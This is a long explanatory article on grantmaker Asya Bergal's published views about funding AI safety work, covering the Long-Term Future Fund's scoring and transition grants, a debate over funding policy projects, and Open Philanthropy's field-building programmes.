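# Asya Bergal's public views on AI safety funding and field-building

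## Asya Bergal's work as a grantmaker

Asya Bergal is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, where she funds work to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. From 2020 to 2023 she was also a manager, and then the chair, of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The fund used donations to make mostly small grants for reducing catastrophic risks, especially from AI, and closed in 2026. She has written publicly, nearly always on internet forums, about which AI projects deserve money, why funders should pay newcomers to try the work, and what holds the field back.

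AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of its early money came from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which gave the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) its name. In a question-and-answer thread in December 2020, the LTFF named advanced AI and pandemics as the risks it most wanted to address. AI had received far more of the money, roughly 19 times as much as pandemics by one commenter's count of the grants up to that point. Jonas Vollmer, who ran the fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, said a shortage of applications on pandemics was an important reason.

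The fund made most of its technical grants in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's outputs and rewards the model for the ones they prefer. This works only as far as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Bergal, writing as abergal on the forum LessWrong, explained that the worry is about superhuman systems in particular. She thinks much of the current work with human feedback does not directly address how to reward behaviour whose consequences are "too complicated for humans to understand". Grantmakers call such research object-level work because it addresses the problem itself, as opposed to recruiting, training or funding the people who work on it.

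### From research to grantmaking

Bergal has a degree in computer science and engineering from MIT. According to Coefficient Giving's staff biography, *Asya Bergal*, she previously worked as a trader and software engineer at a cryptocurrency hedge fund and as a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, where her work included interviews on AI risk. Her biography in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023) also lists a research fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and some writing for a newsletter on alignment research.

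She joined the LTFF in June 2020 as a fund manager, one of the mostly part-time evaluators who decided on its grants. In February 2021 she succeeded Matt Wage as chair, and in April she started at Open Philanthropy. She held both posts for the next two and a half years.

Bergal at first split her time at Open Philanthropy equally between grants for technical AI safety and field-building, which is work that increases the number or ability of the people and organisations in a field. The EA Forum's reference page *Building the field of AI safety* defines the term more broadly, as anything aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. *Building the field of AI safety* (2026), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes its core as developing talent and creating infrastructure. In practice this includes courses, fellowships, student groups and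 conferences. Coefficient Giving prefers the term capacity building, and Bergal now works on it full time as an associate program officer. Bergal (2026) writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that her team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. By comparison, the whole LTFF gave out about $1.3 million in the year she joined it.

Bergal's jobs at the LTFF and Open Philanthropy overlapped less than an outsider might expect. In September 2023 she estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Caleb Parikh, the project lead of EA Funds, wrote in the same thread that having a chair employed at Open Philanthropy had "helped less than one might naively think". He had the impression that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but could not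 afford. Linchuan Zhang, another fund manager, thought the arrangement had done some harm, and attributed part of the fund's past dysfunction to Bergal's uncertainty about whether her time did more good there or at Open Philanthropy. This was Zhang's interpretation of her motives, and Zhang admitted being puzzled about how the numbers could add up.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund worked

In 2020, five volunteers ran the LTFF: Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Bergal. They took applications in three rounds a year. In 2020 they received 211 applications and made 34 grants, or about one for every six applications. The grants averaged about $38,000.

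Each manager scored a proposal from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and the fund averaged the scores. An average of 2.5 was enough for a grant. In practice, this threshold was the LTFF's funding bar, the minimum expected value a proposal needed. Expected value is the good a project would do, weighted by the chance that it does it. The LTFF generally paid for whatever met the bar without explicitly counting how much money it had left. Gleave warned that scores from different rounds were not directly comparable, so the bar did not represent a fixed amount of good.

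Because the fund averages its managers' scores, the list of grants is an unreliable guide to any one manager's opinions. For example, a proposal scored 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2 would average 2.6 and be funded, although four of the five managers put it below the threshold. Scores of 4, 3, 3, 3 and −2 would average only 2.2, so the proposal would be rejected despite having four managers in favour. Vollmer liked that this let an excited minority carry a grant, and thought the fund might even lower the threshold a little. Gleave was less sure and wanted to review past grants on which the managers' scores had differed widely, to see whether the fund should lean towards consensus or fund anything that one manager was excited about.

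All but one of the grants in the November 2020 round went to individuals. Habryka gave the fullest explanation. Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many private donors disliked giving to individuals and young organisations, because gifts to recipients without charity status were not tax-deductible. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which then handled the fund's legal side, had set up a way around this problem. The managers also knew enough people to get references quickly on someone with no track record. Without the LTFF, Habryka thought, there would be a large gap in funding for people who wanted to start a project or enter a new subject. Bergal agreed with this and with Gleave's view that the fund supported people until organisations grew large enough to hire them.

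Many of these were transition grants, which let someone retrain for AI safety work or try it out. Gleave expected most of them to end after one term. The fund practised what its managers called hits-based giving, accepting that many projects would fail for the sake of a few that did very well. It therefore held returning grantees to a higher standard than first-time applicants. Grantees had to report how they had spent the money, but the managers otherwise reviewed old grants only informally, because most were too small to justify a detailed evaluation.

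As chair, Bergal brought in temporary guest managers and replaced the three rounds with rolling applications, an idea she credited to Ozzie Gooen. In 2023 she guessed that the rolling system had given the fund's impact a pretty big boost by bringing in proposals that no other funder would have seen. She also stopped requiring detailed public reports on the grants and let some grantees stay out of the public record. In August 2023 she announced that she was stepping down, and Habryka expected her to leave that October.

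### The public record and its limits

The earliest substantial source for Bergal's views is the LTFF's "Ask Us Anything" thread of 4 to 7 December 2020, in which the fund's managers answered questions from the public. Bergal, who had been a manager for six months, began a long answer about what she was not excited to fund by calling it "my personal take, not representing the whole fund". She added that there was a lot of healthy disagreement among the managers, and that the fund made many grants that at least one of them considered below the bar. Another manager's answer, such as Gleave's or Habryka's, therefore cannot be taken as her view unless she endorsed it, as she did on small grants to individuals.

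Bergal's posts as chair require a different sort of caution. In March 2021 she published an appeal about the fund's room for more funding, meaning how much more money it could spend without lowering its bar. Because she was asking for donations, she had a reason to describe the opportunities favorably, though she was also best placed to judge them. Her August 2023 reflections, published with the announcement that she was leaving, are more critical. They focus so much on what had gone wrong that people who read the draft thought her overall view of the fund was negative, and she added a section to correct that impression. Her admissions against her own interest, such as accepting a fair share of the blame for slow decisions, are among the most reliable evidence that posts like these can provide.

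Bergal was one of nine people listed on a second "Ask Us Anything" thread, posted on 30 August 2023. By then she worked at Open Philanthropy. Her profile on the EA Forum, where she also posts as abergal, has a notice that her views are her own and not her employer's, and she began one comment in the thread with "Speaking for myself, not Open Philanthropy". In that comment she guessed which grants Habryka had in mind when calling some recent opportunities among the best in the fund's history, and added in a footnote that she was neither agreeing nor disagreeing. At other times she has written as an employee, for example when she answered a complaint about Open Philanthropy's conduct after checking with colleagues. Comments that Bergal marks as her own are good evidence of what she thought at the time, but not necessarily of independent expertise. After a discussion of policy projects that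 the LTFF had turned down, she cautioned that her views on specific grants drew heavily on people she had consulted.

The grants are a weaker guide to any one person's opinion. In 2020 the fund decided each grant by averaging votes. By 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications, and Bergal chose the manager and gave a second opinion. She therefore had a large influence on the fund's choices, but a reader who knows only that the LTFF paid for a project cannot tell whether she was enthusiastic or merely did not object. Written explanations would help, but they became rarer during her tenure. The fund published detailed reports on its grants through 2021, then only listed them in a database until a new report in 2023. Meanwhile, the number of grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. Bergal defended this by saying that, at least for this fund, she had always cared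 more about making additional good grants than about publishing more reasoning, though she allowed that others might reasonably disagree.

Calls for proposals are even less like personal statements. They set out what an institution has decided to fund, and the person named at the top may only have posted them. The clearest example is an Open Philanthropy call for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. The section on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, was posted from Bergal's account, but she explained in a comment that the researcher Chris Olah had written it. She and a colleague, Nick Beckstead, had only given feedback, and they posted it on Olah's behalf so that Olah wouldn't feel obliged to answer comments.

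Since 2023, Bergal has mostly published institutional posts. Under the username abergal, she posted on LessWrong an advertisement for a full-time LTFF chair (5 October 2023), a notice of changes to Open Philanthropy's funding for career development and transitions (4 December 2023), and two calls for proposals (14 August 2024), one for work that builds capacity to address AI risk and one for programmes and events. On 22 July 2025, she announced on the EA Forum that Open Philanthropy was closing its programme for university groups and handing most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organisation. She wrote that post entirely on behalf of the team. These posts are not statements of her personal beliefs, though she may well have agreed with everything in them.

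Bergal's only long personal statement from these later years is *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published on 10 March 2026, together with her replies to readers. She wrote it from "my personal perspective" but added that a number of her colleagues share her position. Some of its evidence comes from surveys that her team ran, partly to evaluate its own grants, and some comes from career stories that she calls somewhat cherry-picked. The post is strong evidence of her opinions in 2026 but weaker evidence of when she formed them. For instance, she says she gave up technical grantmaking because she judged the capacity-building team to be several times more impactful, but she was recalling that judgment later.

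## Which projects deserve funding

### Value and execution

In the Long-Term Future Fund's first question-and-answer thread (2020), a reader asked why the fund usually turned applications down. Bergal said she first considered whether a project would be valuable enough for the long-term future if the applicant carried it out well, and then whether there was strong enough evidence that the applicant would do so. Apart from applications that were obviously a poor fit, most of her rejections were because the project was not valuable enough, and a minority were because of doubts about execution.

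Many applications were a poor fit for the fund. Habryka gave the example of a local charity that wanted to help people recycle more, and he suspected that such applicants sent the same text to many funders. Vollmer estimated that the fund accepted 15 to 30% of the applications that were not obvious rejections.

Bergal listed eight more specific reasons that had each come up more than once. Five concern the project's value. Some projects would help in the medium term but not the long term. Some applicants wanted to answer a question that she thought was unimportant, or chose an unpromising way to answer it. Others offered a solution when she thought the bottleneck was elsewhere, or planned to write for readers who would not receive the work well. The other three reasons concern the applicant. Some applicants had done poor research on similar topics. Some wanted to do movement-building, but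 several people had reported bad experiences with them. Others had no track record or trustworthy reference for a project that would need exceptional execution.

Bergal said the fund often rejected proposals that could be good but were not as good as other things it wanted to support. Vollmer said the fund had declined policy projects, experienced professionals and a professor with tens of thousands of citations because their plans, though often excellent, seemed designed for some goal other than improving the long-term future. In a later comment, posted as abergal, Bergal wrote that small modifications would not be enough to fix such applications, and that the managers would have had to suggest new projects or consider whether the applicant should change careers.

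A reader with a doctorate in physics asked Bergal how she would judge someone with no record in AI safety. She said she checked whether the person's work and credentials were impressive by the standards of their own field and what their references said. She also gave a lot of weight to whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic, and to her impression of the person after talking with them. She applied a lower bar to newcomers testing their fit than to people she already knew who proposed object-level work.

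### What alignment grants depend on

In the same thread, Bergal named some beliefs that would change her grants if she held them. For example, she would be unlikely to fund alignment work if she thought AI systems' capabilities were "perfectly entangled" with their ability to learn human preferences. Any system powerful enough to be dangerous would then also be good at learning what people want, so research on teaching it to do so would add little. Her condition as worded does not quite remove the need for alignment work, since a system could learn what people want without acting on it.

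Bergal would be unlikely to fund any work on AI risk, including policy research, if institutions had such strong incentives that nobody would build a potentially catastrophic system without taking maximal precautions. The case for her AI grants therefore rests on the claims that making AI more capable does not automatically make it aligned, and that developers cannot be relied on to be careful enough by themselves.

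Third, if another intelligent species similar to humans was overwhelmingly likely to settle the part of the universe within our reach, Bergal would be unlikely to fund work on any existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential) except AI. She did not explain the exception. Presumably human extinction would matter less if a similar civilisation took our place, but a hostile AI could spread and threaten that civilisation too.

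Bergal called these a small sample of her uncertainties and was not sure they were the most crucial. She expected most research on such questions to produce evidence too weak to change her decisions, and was more excited about research aimed at finding promising new interventions.

Bergal described her approach to funding within AI safety as "fairly unopinionated". She was willing to fund anything that she thought a large enough group of smart researchers would find promising. This let her support research programmes that contradicted one another, but it also meant that her view of a project's value depended on what established researchers already took seriously. If she were certain that very advanced AI was coming soon and would consist of large neural networks, she would be unlikely to fund speculative work on other routes to it. If she thought it overwhelmingly unlikely that neural networks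 would lead to very advanced AI, the effect on her grants would be less clear, because research on current systems might still help to build the field.

Open Philanthropy was more selective in its 2021 call for alignment projects, asking for work in particular directions. But Olah wrote the interpretability section, so the call is poor evidence that Bergal herself had become more selective. Her doubts about research on human feedback are better evidence that she had her own preferences.

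### Wanted and unwanted work

One manager's answer in the 2020 thread listed neglected subjects on which the fund would welcome applications. The answer is probably Bergal's, because Gleave wrote the other main answer and Vollmer replied to a similar question by agreeing with "Adam and Asya". The list included how information security affects AI development, and whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a world with many advanced AI systems. It also included tools for detecting dangerous actors, ways to make institutions more competent, new ways to spread longtermist values, and the likelihood and moral value of extraterrestrial life. The writer warned that these were largely things they happened to have been thinking about, and "definitely not my fully-endorsed answer". Overall, they wanted work that had a solid longtermist justification but was less similar to what longtermists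 were already doing.

Bergal certainly wrote the list of things she was not excited to fund, which had three entries:

- **General science and technology.** She made an exception for advances that would help to reduce existential risk more than they helped everything else. She saw no strong case that faster economic growth in general makes humanity safer.
- **Climate change mitigation.** She thought climate change unlikely to threaten humanity's existence directly, or to be an especially good place to reduce other existential risks, and noted that it was not very neglected. She was open to funding research that might change her mind.
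- **Most self-improvement projects.** Her example was material to help longtermists think better about their personal problems. She knew people who did this well but expected most proposals to be poor.

She also endorsed two of Gleave's entries. He was wary of people and organisations that sought influence without a clear plan for using it, and of movement-building that added people at the expense of quality or diversity. Bergal said she would be sad if her list stopped anyone from applying, and that a well-justified application could change her mind.

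### The grants she explained

The best record of how Bergal applied her test is the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, in which each manager signed the explanations they wrote. She recommended $71,500 for Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, to improve a free online course on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy. She argued that economists had already influenced longtermist thinking, and that the course might reach students who would take up such work once they encountered it. She had spoken to Korinek, read large parts of a paper he had co-written and skimmed the course materials. She saw a significant chance that the course would have little impact, at least at first, because even if it attracted the 50 students he hoped for, it was possible that none would become really excited. She supported it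 because later runs could reach more people.

A grant of $5,280 paid for technical support for Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, which interviews researchers about reducing existential risk from AI. Bergal had listened to or read several episodes. She thought researchers revealed their motives and their confidence in their conclusions better in informal conversation than in published papers. Each episode had 200 to 400 downloads, which one guide placed in the top 10 to 25% of podcasts. She called that a dubious measure, but the downloads and a few personal accounts of the podcast's usefulness were enough for her.

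Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had a new longtermist team that had proposed only broad directions, so Bergal based her decision mainly on its three researchers, assessing them much as she would have assessed independent ones. She had not read any written work by one of them, Linchuan Zhang, who later became an LTFF manager. She relied on his forecasting record, some of his forum comments and her impression that several researchers she knew thought he was smart. The fund paid $70,000, a quarter of what Rethink had requested, which she guessed was the fund's fair share given Rethink's other possible funders. Of the three proposed directions, she preferred polling and testing how to talk to the public about longtermism, because she saw a clear and pressing need for it.

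These explanations show that she did not require much evidence. A conversation, a few hours of reading and the opinions of people she trusted could be enough, especially for a small grant with a large possible upside. She also states the main reason a grant might fail, which makes her reasoning easier to check.

In her August 2023 reflections, Bergal named seven grants that she considered "great" in retrospect. Two went to alignment researchers: David Krueger, who was starting a laboratory at Cambridge, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents. The other five went to projects that helped people enter the field, learn about it or make forecasts. SERI MATS pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, while AXRP and Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, explain the subject. On Manifold Markets, people bet play money on future events, and in the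 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters and specialists estimated the chances of catastrophe. Bergal had not argued for all seven grants herself; Gleave, for instance, wrote the case for Krueger's.

### Projects that could do harm

Bergal thought a failed project could do harm. Asked in 2020 which projects could make things worse, she began with those that speed up a risky technology without speeding up safety even more. Most of her other examples were of projects that could hinder later efforts. A careless approach to policymakers could make them less willing to listen in future or lead them to bad decisions that are hard to reverse. Movement-building could give a bad first impression of longtermists, and some projects could attract controversy. A weak team could also take a role that a better one would have filled. She thought that if a large high-school outreach project went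 badly, the next one would have much more trouble winning over parents.

Ozzie Gooen, who later served as a guest manager, saw the worry about weak teams as a warning sign. He argued that companies often start projects with imperfect teams and disband them if they fail, but people seem to expect non-profits never to close, so funders must be very sure before they start one. Bergal replied that she did not think most projects would do harm, and that it seemed fairly rare for a weak team to block a better one. She saw the shortage of projects with any real chance of success as the greater limit. She suggested a financial safety net for people who did good work and then closed a project, though she worried that it could create bad incentives.

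Gleave estimated that caution about serious harm affected fewer than 10% of the fund's decisions. The proportion was higher in community building, biosecurity and policy.

### The dispute over policy work

On 12 August 2022, a policy advocate named Sam, posting as weeatquince (2022), argued in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the LTFF invited policy applications but almost never funded them. Sam knew of five competent groups that the fund had rejected, and could find only one policy grant in its public reports, a 2019 grant to Sam's own project. As an applicant, Sam had an interest in the matter, but had shown the fund a draft and praised its openness.

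Bergal accepted much of the description. She distinguished policy research, which the fund regularly supported, from projects that deal directly with policymakers, for which she had a much higher bar. She could think of only three grants of the latter sort in the previous year, two of them for new projects. She endorsed the higher bar and suspected that her opinion had strongly influenced the fund's decisions. She gave four ways in which such projects could do harm:

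- They could push for harmful policies.
- They could turn important issues into partisan ones.
- They could make people who care about the long-term future seem incompetent, unrealistic or unpleasant to work with.
- They could "take up the space", so that others felt they had to work through the existing project.

She also doubted the benefits. Many of the rejected projects were for AI policy work, and she thought the field did not have very good concrete requests to make of policymakers. She expressed this view in August 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a major political subject.

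Bergal consulted advisers who worked in policy about borderline cases. They knew more than she did, and they had a legitimate stake in the decision because a badly run project could damage their own work. But she found that they disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so the choice of adviser mattered a great deal.

Sam worried that this may set the combined bar higher than any one adviser would, because several advisers can each block a project for different reasons. For example, if three advisers each independently rejected half of all proposals, only one in eight would survive. Habryka answered that the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts. He conceded, however, that a negative opinion on a policy project usually ended its chances, and that the fund might ask more people about policy than about other subjects. Another commenter pointed out that the four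 managers listed on the fund's website all had computer science degrees and no policy experience. Bergal replied that the page was out of date and that Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies and think tanks, had joined.

Sam objected more broadly that funders counted the risks of acting but not of refusing. A grant can make a project safer, for instance by paying for a good communications person, and a refusal can miss a rare opportunity like the one COVID created. Ian David Moss, another commenter, agreed and answered Bergal's four risks in turn. He argued that harmful policies rarely pass because so many competing interests have to accept them, and that longtermism had not become a partisan issue even after Carrick Flynn's recent campaign for Congress. He also argued that incompetent advocates would not get far enough to do much damage, and that policymakers already hear from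 so many groups that one more would hardly crowd out the rest.

Bergal replied on 15 August, agreeing that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful policies or partisanship, but she defended her concerns about the other two risks. She said advocates often do get some official's attention and leave an impression whether or not their policy succeeds. In areas other than policy, she had also seen people avoid a subject because they thought someone else was already working on it, or because they felt awkward about not joining the existing project. Her main disagreement was about the upside. She could not remember rejecting any policy project that seemed to have a huge upside, and with limited time she preferred to save detailed risk analysis for projects that did. Moss agreed that policy projects should be judged mainly on their upside, but did not accept that extreme caution was a good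 substitute for analysing the risks.

The central question is therefore how good the available policy proposals are, and Sam returned to it on 2 September. In two years of policy work, Sam had never run out of low-risk requests to make about AI, such as caution in military uses and incentives for government to hire competent, risk-aware staff. One database held more than 250 proposals for reducing existential risks. Sam also reported that the parliamentary group supported by the 2019 grant had achieved about one policy change for every nine months and £35,000 spent. Yet Sam agreed that British AI policy had very little chance of reducing existential risk.

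Sam's strongest point was that none of the rejected applications had focused on AI, so Bergal's doubt about AI proposals could not explain the rejections. Sam thought AI was about three times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as biological and unforeseen risks, but that British policy could reduce those other risks about six times as easily. On those rough numbers, policy work on the other risks would be about twice as valuable as policy work on AI. Bergal did not reply in the thread.

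## Paying people to enter the field

### The case for a cheap trial

Bergal thought some of the Long-Term Future Fund's most valuable grants paid smart people to move into AI safety from other fields. She said this in the fund's first question-and-answer thread, replying to the reader with a physics doctorate. She said her objection to untested applicants whose projects needed exceptional execution did not apply to a former physics student starting AI safety work. She thought most of the value of such a grant would come from helping someone move into a field where they might turn out to be really good, and little from the research they did during the grant.

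Bergal's argument assumes that a funder cannot tell in advance who will be good at AI safety research, but can find out cheaply by paying someone's living costs for a few months. Someone who turns out to be good may stay for decades, in which case Bergal felt she had "in some sense paid for a whole lifetime of high-quality AI safety research". Otherwise, they can return to their old career, and the fund has lost one small grant. A trial can therefore be worth funding even if it will probably fail. Her bar was lower for newcomers than for people she already knew who proposed object-level work, because a funder learns less about the ability of someone familiar, so the project has to justify more of the cost.

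Bergal looked for newcomers with strong work in their previous field, good credentials and good references, all of which are evidence of general ability. A sensible proposal and a conversation help show whether the applicant understands the new field. The grant is a way to find out whether the person can do alignment research, since none of these signs proves it.

Gleave explained in the Long-Term Future Fund thread why employers do not run these trials themselves. Most are "quite rightly" risk-averse, he wrote, because firing people hurts morale, and internships and probation periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. They therefore often pass over candidates who might be either excellent or poor. A grant lets such a person build a portfolio that makes them a safer hire.

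Bergal did not put numbers on her argument. The following figures are an illustration and not hers. Suppose that a $50,000 grant gives someone a 5% chance of a 20-year career in AI safety, and that each year of that career is worth $100,000 more than it costs. The costs include salary, supervision and whatever good the person would have done in another job. The expected return on the grant is then:

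0.05 × 20 × $100,000 = $100,000

This is twice the cost of the grant, even though 19 out of 20 such grants fail. But if the person had an even chance of entering the field anyway, the grant can take credit for only half of the return, and it just breaks even. Other changes to the assumptions matter as much or more:

| Assumption changed | Expected return on $50,000 |
|---|---|
| None | $100,000 |
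| Even chance of entering the field anyway | $50,000 |
| Chance of success is 2.5% | $50,000 |
| Career lasts 5 years | $25,000 |
| Future benefits discounted by 5% a year | about $62,000 |
| Successful grantee takes a job from someone almost as good, adding only $20,000 a year | $20,000 |

A funder can estimate the chance of success and the length of careers by following up with its grantees. The value of a year's research is much harder to estimate and could easily be several times higher or lower than the figure here. The last row depends on how many jobs there are.

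### Independent research as a bridge

In the same thread, commenter Linda Linsefors argued that AI safety organisations had too few openings for everyone who wanted to help, and that entry-level jobs were so competitive that a rejection was not a strong sign that the applicant would have done badly. Bergal agreed and said this was one reason she was "currently excited about funding independent work".

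A shortage of jobs both strengthens and weakens the case for transition grants. It leaves good people unhired, so a funder can find them. But a grantee who does well may still not get a job, or may get one that another good candidate would have filled. The grants have their full benefit only if organisations grow, or if people can do useful work without joining one.

Gleave often saw extremely talented people fail to get into AI doctoral programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier. He was counting on organisations to grow, so he was happy for the LTFF to offer "bridge" funding to people who were likely to be good enough to hire within a few years. However, he doubted that a large share of researchers should work independently for long, because organisations provided structure and mentorship, and independent work could make it harder to return to a traditional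 career. If organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster. He would still fund long-term independent work if there was a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Other managers were more willing to fund it because they worried about bad incentives in established institutions, especially universities.

Linsefors replied that there was already "proof of concept", since the founders of the first AI safety organisations had no mentors in the subject, and that independent researchers now had more support than those founders did. Linsefors regarded an organisation as little more than a settled collaboration between people who used to work independently, and did not expect the existing ones to keep up with the growth of the field. Linsefors also argued that fierce competition for jobs at these organisations would push people to pursue whatever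 looked good to employers.

The founders show that good work can begin outside an institution. But they are the ones who succeeded, and Linsefors gave no figures for people who worked alone and gave up. The founders also went on to build organisations, so their careers fit Gleave's view of independent work as a bridge at least as well as they fit the idea of working independently for life.

Bergal did not join this part of the exchange. She had agreed that jobs were scarce and that grants could support people until organisations had room for them, which is an argument for temporary independent work. The fund did support some people for longer. In November 2020 it renewed its grants to Robert Miles and Joe Collman, whom it had first funded in 2019.

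Some later programmes give researchers without an employer much of the support that Gleave valued. MATS, the mentoring programme that Bergal counted among the fund's great grants, has an extension phase for researchers who have finished its main course. They keep a mentor, whom they usually see less often, and get a research manager and office space while they turn their findings into publications and plan their careers.

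### Whether talent is enough

If a newcomer's ability matters more than their project, a fund could pay able people without judging their projects. A commenter called xccf proposed this in March 2021, after Bergal appealed for donations in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (abergal, 2021). The fund expected to reject about 80% of that round's applicants. xccf reasoned that if the fund would not pay a person the wage they asked for, that person would do more good by earning it elsewhere and donating it. Bergal replied that many rejected applicants could apply again with projects she would like better. She guessed that some people would do more good by earning and donating, but she could not tell which ones from a single application.

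xccf then suggested funding anyone who met "a particular talent bar". This would save the managers time. It would also make applicants less likely to tailor their plans to what funders liked, which xccf feared would make longtermists think more and more alike.

Bergal said the fund already gave a lot of weight to talent, and sometimes paid for work it was less excited about to support someone's career. But she opposed using talent as the only test. She thought much of a grant's impact came through its effect on the surrounding field, and that weak work lowered its quality and attracted more weak work.

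On 8 April xccf compared the fund with academic peer review. Reviewers judge finished papers instead of plans, and they have more time and more experience than the fund's managers. They still miss important work, and xccf cited a list of 34 cases in which reviewers had rejected research that later won a Nobel Prize. If breakthroughs come from mavericks, a fund that supports what it expects others to consider good will filter out the people it most needs. xccf also doubted that weak work did much damage, because people would probably forget it. xccf thought it would be better to fund many perspectives and use open discussion to decide which were good.

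Bergal replied the same day, writing that most academic fields are well established, whereas AI safety was very new. Talented newcomers might read what had been published so far, find its authors "amateurish" and decide to have nothing to do with them. She gave the example of cryonics, the practice of freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. She quoted Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote in a report on how young fields grow that cryonics had failed to grow and attracted little funding and great scepticism from mainstream scientists. She doubted that most of the weak work the fund might support would cripple a field in this way, but thought it would affect what kind of people wanted to join.

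Both relied on cases selected for their outcomes. The Nobel Prize examples prove that reviewers reject some excellent work, but nobody can tell whether looser standards would help without knowing how much bad work reviewers also reject. The passage Bergal quoted describes the poor reputation of cryonics but does not show that weak research caused it. Scientists may have stayed away because they doubted that revival was possible.

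xccf's worry about herd behaviour applies directly to Bergal's own method, since she was willing to fund whatever enough smart researchers found promising. She pointed out that the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different views and gave extra weight to one manager's strong enthusiasm. This protects unusual applicants, but only if at least one manager likes their ideas.

Bergal's concern about weak work also complicates her case for cheap trials, because a failed grant can do harm beyond the money spent. In the illustration above, the average grant returns $50,000 more than it costs, and 95% of grants fail. If each failure put off able people whose contributions would have been worth about $53,000, the gain would disappear. Such a loss is unlikely when the grantee spends the time studying, since few outsiders will see the results. The risk is greater when someone publishes poor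 research or is the first to introduce others to the field.

### Open Philanthropy's programmes

On 16 July 2021 Bergal and her Open Philanthropy colleague Claire Zabel published *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, which invited proposals for camps, scholarships and workshops for promising people aged 15 to 25, and for podcasts, videos, books and other ways to spread longtermist ideas. Applicants could ask for three months' pay to develop an idea, or for budgets of millions of dollars a year. Bergal wrote in a comment that there was no set maximum, because she expected a shortage of promising applications, rather than cost, to limit spending. A year later her colleague Eli Rose (2022) reported in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* that Open Philanthropy had received 93 applications and given out more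 than $5 million.

In October 2021, Bergal also advertised the Open Phil AI Fellowship to a mailing list for women in machine learning. The fellowship gave current and incoming doctoral students up to five years of support, including tuition and a stipend of $40,000 a year.

In August 2022, Bergal and Zabel answered questions about two more programmes in *[AMA] Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships*. The University Group Organizer Fellowship paid people to run student groups on subjects such as effective altruism, rationality and AI safety. The Century Fellowship gave particularly promising people early in their careers more than $100,000 a year for two years.

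Bergal wrote the section on which organisers to fund, and her standards reflect her fear of putting off able newcomers. She wanted organisers to be open-minded and truth-seeking, to understand their subject or know where their understanding was weak, and to be socially skilled enough not to be very off-putting. She was less keen on ambitious organisers who understood the subject poorly, because they could misrepresent it to more people. She was more lenient in remote places, where a better organiser was less likely to come along, and with people who worked behind the scenes or alongside stronger colleagues. Even so, the programme had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers her team had evaluated directly.

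Bergal added that she could be wrong in either direction. Weak organisers might do little harm, in which case the programme should have funded more people. Or her bar might have been too low, and the programme might have made the community less useful to its most promising members and damaged trust within it. She and xccf had argued over much the same possibilities the year before.

Zabel, who wrote most of the rest, made a calculation similar to the one for transition grants. She thought raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it increased the chance of getting a very strong group instead of an average one by 5 percentage points. But she worried that generous pay would attract people who did not share the programme's goals, especially because the results of organising are hard to measure. After a reader raised a related point, Bergal added genuine care for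 the group's aims to her essential criteria. She thought the programme should try hard to screen out people who wanted only the money.

Open Philanthropy closed the Century Fellowship to applications in September 2023. It gave university organisers about $5.9 million between 2022 and April 2024, and closed its programme for university groups in 2025.

The career development and transition programme is the closest to the LTFF's transition grants. Open Philanthropy launched it in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study. In December 2023, Bergal and Bastian Stern announced that it was also open to people later in their careers, and to independent study, unpaid internships and periods of exploration, some of which it had already been funding. One of their examples was a recent physics PhD who wanted six months to study machine learning and try interpretability projects, very similar to the case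 a reader had put to Bergal three years earlier. The programme recommended $6.7 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions*.

Under the programme's current terms, set out in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, the funder accepts that an applicant's plans may be unlikely to work out and can reject promising people who can get equivalent money elsewhere. Such rejections partly address the problem of paying for careers that would have happened anyway, but some applicants might enter the field without any grant.

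In August 2024 Rose and Bergal replaced the 2021 outreach call, which had sought to increase the number of longtermists in general, with two new ones. The AI call funds work that builds capacity to address risks from advanced AI, including training, mentorship, events, groups and media. It is open to individuals and organisations, and is not mainly for object-level research. Rose and Bergal were still excited about new training programmes in technical alignment, but thought other subjects, such as information security and the governance of computing power, might be more neglected. The other call funds programmes and events on a wider range of subjects, including effective altruism and biosecurity.

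### What happened to the grantees

In 2023 a reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's April grant report asked what fraction of people with grants for learning new skills were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund had no public figures, but replied that its rough internal checks suggested the grants were often useful and that people often moved into valuable work quickly. It was planning a fuller evaluation, mostly with outside groups. The fund had made such grants since at least 2019, but in large numbers for only a few years.

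Most of the other evidence is about individuals. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund reported that one student had used a grant to study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He produced several publications, graduated three months early and got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to.
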